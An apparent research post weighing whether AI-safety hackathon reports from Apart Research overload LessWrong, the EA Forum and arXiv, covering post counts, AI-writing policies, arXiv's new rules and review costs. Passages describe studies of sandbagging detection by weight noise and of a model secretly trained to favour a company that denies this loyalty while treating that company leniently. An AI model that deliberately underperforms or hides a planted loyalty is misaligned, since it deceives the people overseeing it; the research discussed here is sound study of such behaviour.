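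Complaints about floods of posts are common. A daily reader of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, described 15 to 20 new posts a day. Many were long, came from new users and had hardly any votes, and most of those turned out to be AI-written. Another reader said this matters because a post used to take much longer to write than to read, so its existence was a sign that someone had made an effort.

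A former selector for LASR Labs, an AI safety programme, made a related complaint on LessWrong that people increasingly apply to such programmes because they want a job at a leading AI company. None of these critics mentioned hackathon reports.

### How many reports reach the two sites

LessWrong users can tag posts by subject. On 11 June 2026, the wiki entry by Kran and colleagues listed 40 posts tagged "Apart Research". LessWrong's *Alignment Jam*, the tag page for the early hackathons, lists 13 posts, all of which also carry the Apart tag.

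| Year | Apart Research tag | Median karma | Highest karma | Also tagged Alignment Jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 19.5 | 81 | 1 |
| 2023 | 13 | 18 | 143 | 8 |
| 2024 | 11 | 13 | 44 | 4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 20 | 26 | 0 |
| 2026, to 11 June | 0 | – | – | 0 |

Judging by the titles, only about 15 of the 40 posts present a particular piece of research. The others are mostly newsletters, event notices and summaries of results. The list omits untagged posts, and it may be missing some tagged ones too, since 40 is such a round number.

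Apart counted 485 reports between autumn 2022 and mid-2025, or roughly 175 a year. About 12 tagged research posts appeared in the same period, or one for every 40 reports. Even if three out of four such posts lack the tag, only about a tenth of the reports led to a post.

One LessWrong user counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. At Apart's earlier average rate, posting every team's report would have added about 15 posts a month, or 3%. But reports arrive in bursts, and the events have grown. The 216 reports from June equal about 12 days of accepted posts at February's rate, so a single hackathon could flood LessWrong if most teams posted at once and moderators let them through. The tag list is too early to show whether those teams posted their reports.

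The numbers for arXiv are much larger. Its computer science section received 136,823 articles in 2025, excluding 15,395 filed mainly under other subjects, according to *Article statistics for 2025*. At the earlier rate, a year of hackathon reports would have been 0.13% of that, less than the section received in half a day. The 771 or more reports that teams had submitted by summer 2026 equal about two days of articles. By March 2026, arXiv had received 2,980,812 submissions in total, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page.

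These percentages may understate the problem for someone who reads only AI safety papers, because the reports would all be in that small field. But few of the reports seem to reach such readers. A short search of arXiv finds no paper that names an Apart hackathon.

Such a search can easily miss papers that began at a hackathon. Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* page lists a winning project that proposed to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, by adding noise to the model's weights and watching its performance. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), by Cameron Tice, Philipp Alexander Kreer and others, is about the same idea. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks three people at Apart for support and edits "throughout the duration of the project" but doesn't mention a hackathon. The true number of papers is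 therefore unknown. The objection also isn't about papers like this one, which the team developed with months of help.

### Moderation on LessWrong and the EA Forum

A newcomer's post on LessWrong doesn't go live until a moderator approves it. The moderators look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence, or a contribution to an earlier discussion. One moderator compared a first post to a job application. When they reject a post about AI, they often advise the author to write something short focused on the strongest argument, rather than a long, comprehensive essay. A hackathon report with a literature review and appendices is close to that kind of essay.

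In March 2025 LessWrong adopted a policy on language models. First-time writers could not use any AI-written text. Established users could if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the post and spent at least one minute per 50 words on checking and editing, which is 40 minutes for a 2,000-word report. In the discussion of the policy, a moderator said the site was getting four or five AI-written submissions a day and they were much worse than other submissions.

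The site replaced these rules in 2026. Its announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, admits that the old policy had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. The new procedure has several steps:

- Authors must put AI-written text into a labelled block. This includes human text that a model has substantially revised, and AI text that a human has edited.
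- Light editing by a model needs no label. Neither does code, or research help if the author writes up the findings without borrowing the model's wording.
- Software scans the text outside the blocks and automatically rejects a post that scores too high for AI writing. This now applies to established users as well, with a stricter threshold than before.
- New users still have to meet the same quality standard, and the moderators warn that they probably won't approve a newcomer's post that consists mostly of AI blocks.

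The announcement's reason is that readers want to know what the author believes and to be able to ask why. This applies well to hackathon teams, because a team may be unable to defend a claim published under its own name if a model wrote the discussion section.

Neel Nanda, the hackathon judge, objected that the rule treats very different kinds of help alike. Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model clean it up and then edits the result. Nanda expected readers to take a labelled block as a sign to skip it. The moderators replied that the four posts Nanda had linked were fine; their detector had scored all four zero.

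The EA Forum is more permissive. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial uses while others passed off low-effort AI posts as carefully edited. Since July 2026, the forum has used detection software to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written (EA Forum, 2026). Authors can check the label before they publish and dispute it afterwards. The moderators make poor posts less visible but otherwise let readers decide.

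### Moderation on arXiv

arXiv has tightened its rules three times since October 2025. The first change, which *Attention Authors* (2025) announced on arXiv's own blog, affects survey articles and position papers in computer science. A journal or conference must now accept such a paper after peer review before arXiv will consider it. 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

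This matters for policy hackathons. For example, the critique of *A Narrow Path* from Apart's 2025 policy sprint would probably count as a position paper if its author submitted it to arXiv's computer science section. An award from Apart's judges would not replace acceptance by a journal or conference.

Library Learning Space (2026) reported that in January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Previously, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. People who have already posted in the relevant arXiv section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, linked the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions.

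arXiv asks endorsers to make sure that the paper suits the subject and that the author knows the basics of the field, but doesn't expect them to check whether the results are correct, as a peer reviewer would. A team could easily find an endorser if it has a published member or a contact at Apart who publishes regularly, but a team of newcomers may struggle. arXiv's moderators can still reject an endorsed paper.

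In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the third change (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model produced, arXiv bans them for a year. After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Dietterich's examples of such evidence include references to papers that don't exist and comments that the model left in the text.

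Authors are responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. If a hackathon team divides up the work, a member who only ran the code could presumably be banned because a teammate pasted in invented references. Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The threshold for a ban is also high, and the stray references in *Seemingly Human* would not meet it because those works exist.

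Most of these rules concern who wrote the text or how carelessly they used a model. They do little about a team that writes every word itself and draws a strong conclusion from only 20 trials.

| Rule | Would it stop a weak report that the team wrote itself? |
|---|---|
| LessWrong's review of new users | Often, if the moderators notice the weakness |
| LessWrong's rules on AI text | No |
| EA Forum's AI labels | No, though moderators can make the post less visible |
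| arXiv's limit on surveys and position papers | Only if the report is one of these |
| arXiv's endorsement rule | Only if nobody suitable will endorse the author |
| arXiv's one-year ban | No |

### How well the replies hold up

Apart puts reports on its own website by default. A report appears on LessWrong or arXiv only if its team posts it there, and the low counts suggest that few teams do.

Some reports still appear on LessWrong. One participant wrote up an entry there after the Secret Loyalties Hackathon of July 2026, which was about AI models secretly trained to favour a company, a country or a person. The participant examined a small model supplied by the organisers, first asking it directly about its loyalties and then giving it business and security problems. In the last test, the scenarios differed only in the company's name. The model always denied having a hidden loyalty, but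 it treated the target company more leniently than the other one.

The post is short and clear, and it links to the full report and the code. But it doesn't give the number of prompts or compare the model with a version that had no secret training. Any ordinary model would also deny having a secret loyalty, so a reader learns very little from the first result. The participant partly recognised this by calling the result expected. The difference between companies is more interesting, but a model without the training might show some of it too. A reader has to open the report to find out whether the participant checked this, which is little work for one post but would be a burden for 200 in a week.

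Another reply is that weak posts get few votes and soon drop out of sight. One EA Forum user made this argument against stricter rules for AI writing. Voting works fairly well for people who read only the front page, but it doesn't help moderators, who see a newcomer's post before anyone can vote on it, or the readers who look through new posts and cast the first votes. If those readers give up, as the daily reader of the EA Forum was tempted to, voting stops filtering posts for everyone else.

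Votes are also only a rough measure of quality. A LessWrong moderator had seen obviously AI-written posts reach about 20 karma, slightly more than the median for posts with the Apart tag. Careful posts about null results are likely to get fewer votes than they deserve, since they may interest only the few people who were planning to try the same thing.

In 2025, while trying to raise money to keep Apart running, Esben Kran wrote that most of its working hours went into longer research projects and academic publishing. Kran said this made Apart less visible on LessWrong than it perhaps should have been if it wanted funders to notice. Kran had an interest in saying so, because low visibility is a more comfortable explanation for a funding shortage than weak results, but the tag counts are consistent with the claim.

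Kran also said that Apart should do more to tell the AI safety community about its work, which gives Apart a reason to encourage more posts. Few tagged posts appeared over the following year, with three in the second half of 2025 and none in 2026 up to 11 June.

### What sorting costs

If two judges each spent half an hour on every report from the Global South hackathon, judging would take 216 hours in total, more than five weeks of full-time work. Half an hour is enough to read a report of four to eight pages and glance at the code, but usually not to rerun anything.

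AI models can't yet take over the main part of this job. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that humans would match the experts 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it.

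A moderator who relied on the best of these models to pick the better of two proposals would therefore disagree with the experts in two cases out of five. A single human reviewer would disagree in almost one case out of four, so is not very reliable either. If three people judged each pair independently and went with the majority, their agreement with the experts would rise to about 87%, but this would take three times as much reviewing. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to make the same mistakes.

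*TASTE* is about proposals, and a finished report should be somewhat easier to judge because it has data and code. Models may also help with narrower jobs, such as checking that every reference exists or that the numbers in the abstract match the results. Those checks would catch careless reports, but they wouldn't show whether an experiment had a sensible control.

Apart's judges already do much of this work when they score the submissions. If Apart published their scores and comments next to every report, readers wouldn't have to assess each report without help. Teams might dislike their low scores being public, so Apart would probably have to tell them before the event that scores will be published, or let them opt out.

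### Other ways to publish

The easiest remedy is to keep the report in an archive and not post it to a forum. Forum readers then don't have to sort through it, and the team can still link to it in a job application. But other researchers won't find a null result unless they know to look for it on Apart's website. The archive also depends on Apart's survival, and Apart warned in its mid-2025 appeal that it would have to disband its team without new funding. A second copy in a public research repository would keep the report available if Apart closed, and a searchable index of questions and results would make null results easier to find.

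When a null result comes from an experiment that other people might repeat, a short note is better than silence or a full post. The question, the main numbers and a link to the full report fit into 200 words, so a reader can decide in under a minute whether the result matters to them. LessWrong has a short format called quick takes, which moderators hold to a less strict standard. The team should write the note itself, since moderators would probably reject a newcomer's AI-written summary.

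Apart has often summarized a whole event in one post. For the AI x Democracy Hackathon, Kran shared a post that presented the four winners and pointed readers to the other 19 entries, replacing up to 23 separate posts. A good summary can find readers, as the post on the 2022 interpretability hackathon did when it reached 81 karma.

But these posts mostly cover the winners, and null results are probably more common among the other entries. Apart could add a table with one line per entry, giving the question, the sample size and the result. People could search it for their topic even with 216 entries, and the teams could fill in their own lines when they submit.

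Of these remedies, only review before posting can improve the work. Apart already does this when it comments on the blog posts of teams that want to enter the Studio. It can't do this for every team, but it could also ask judges whether an outside researcher should read each report, and send comments only to the teams whose reports they pick. Those teams would have a good case for posting separately on LessWrong. For most of the others, a line in the event summary and a copy in the archive would be enough, with a short note if they have a null result that someone else is likely to repeat.
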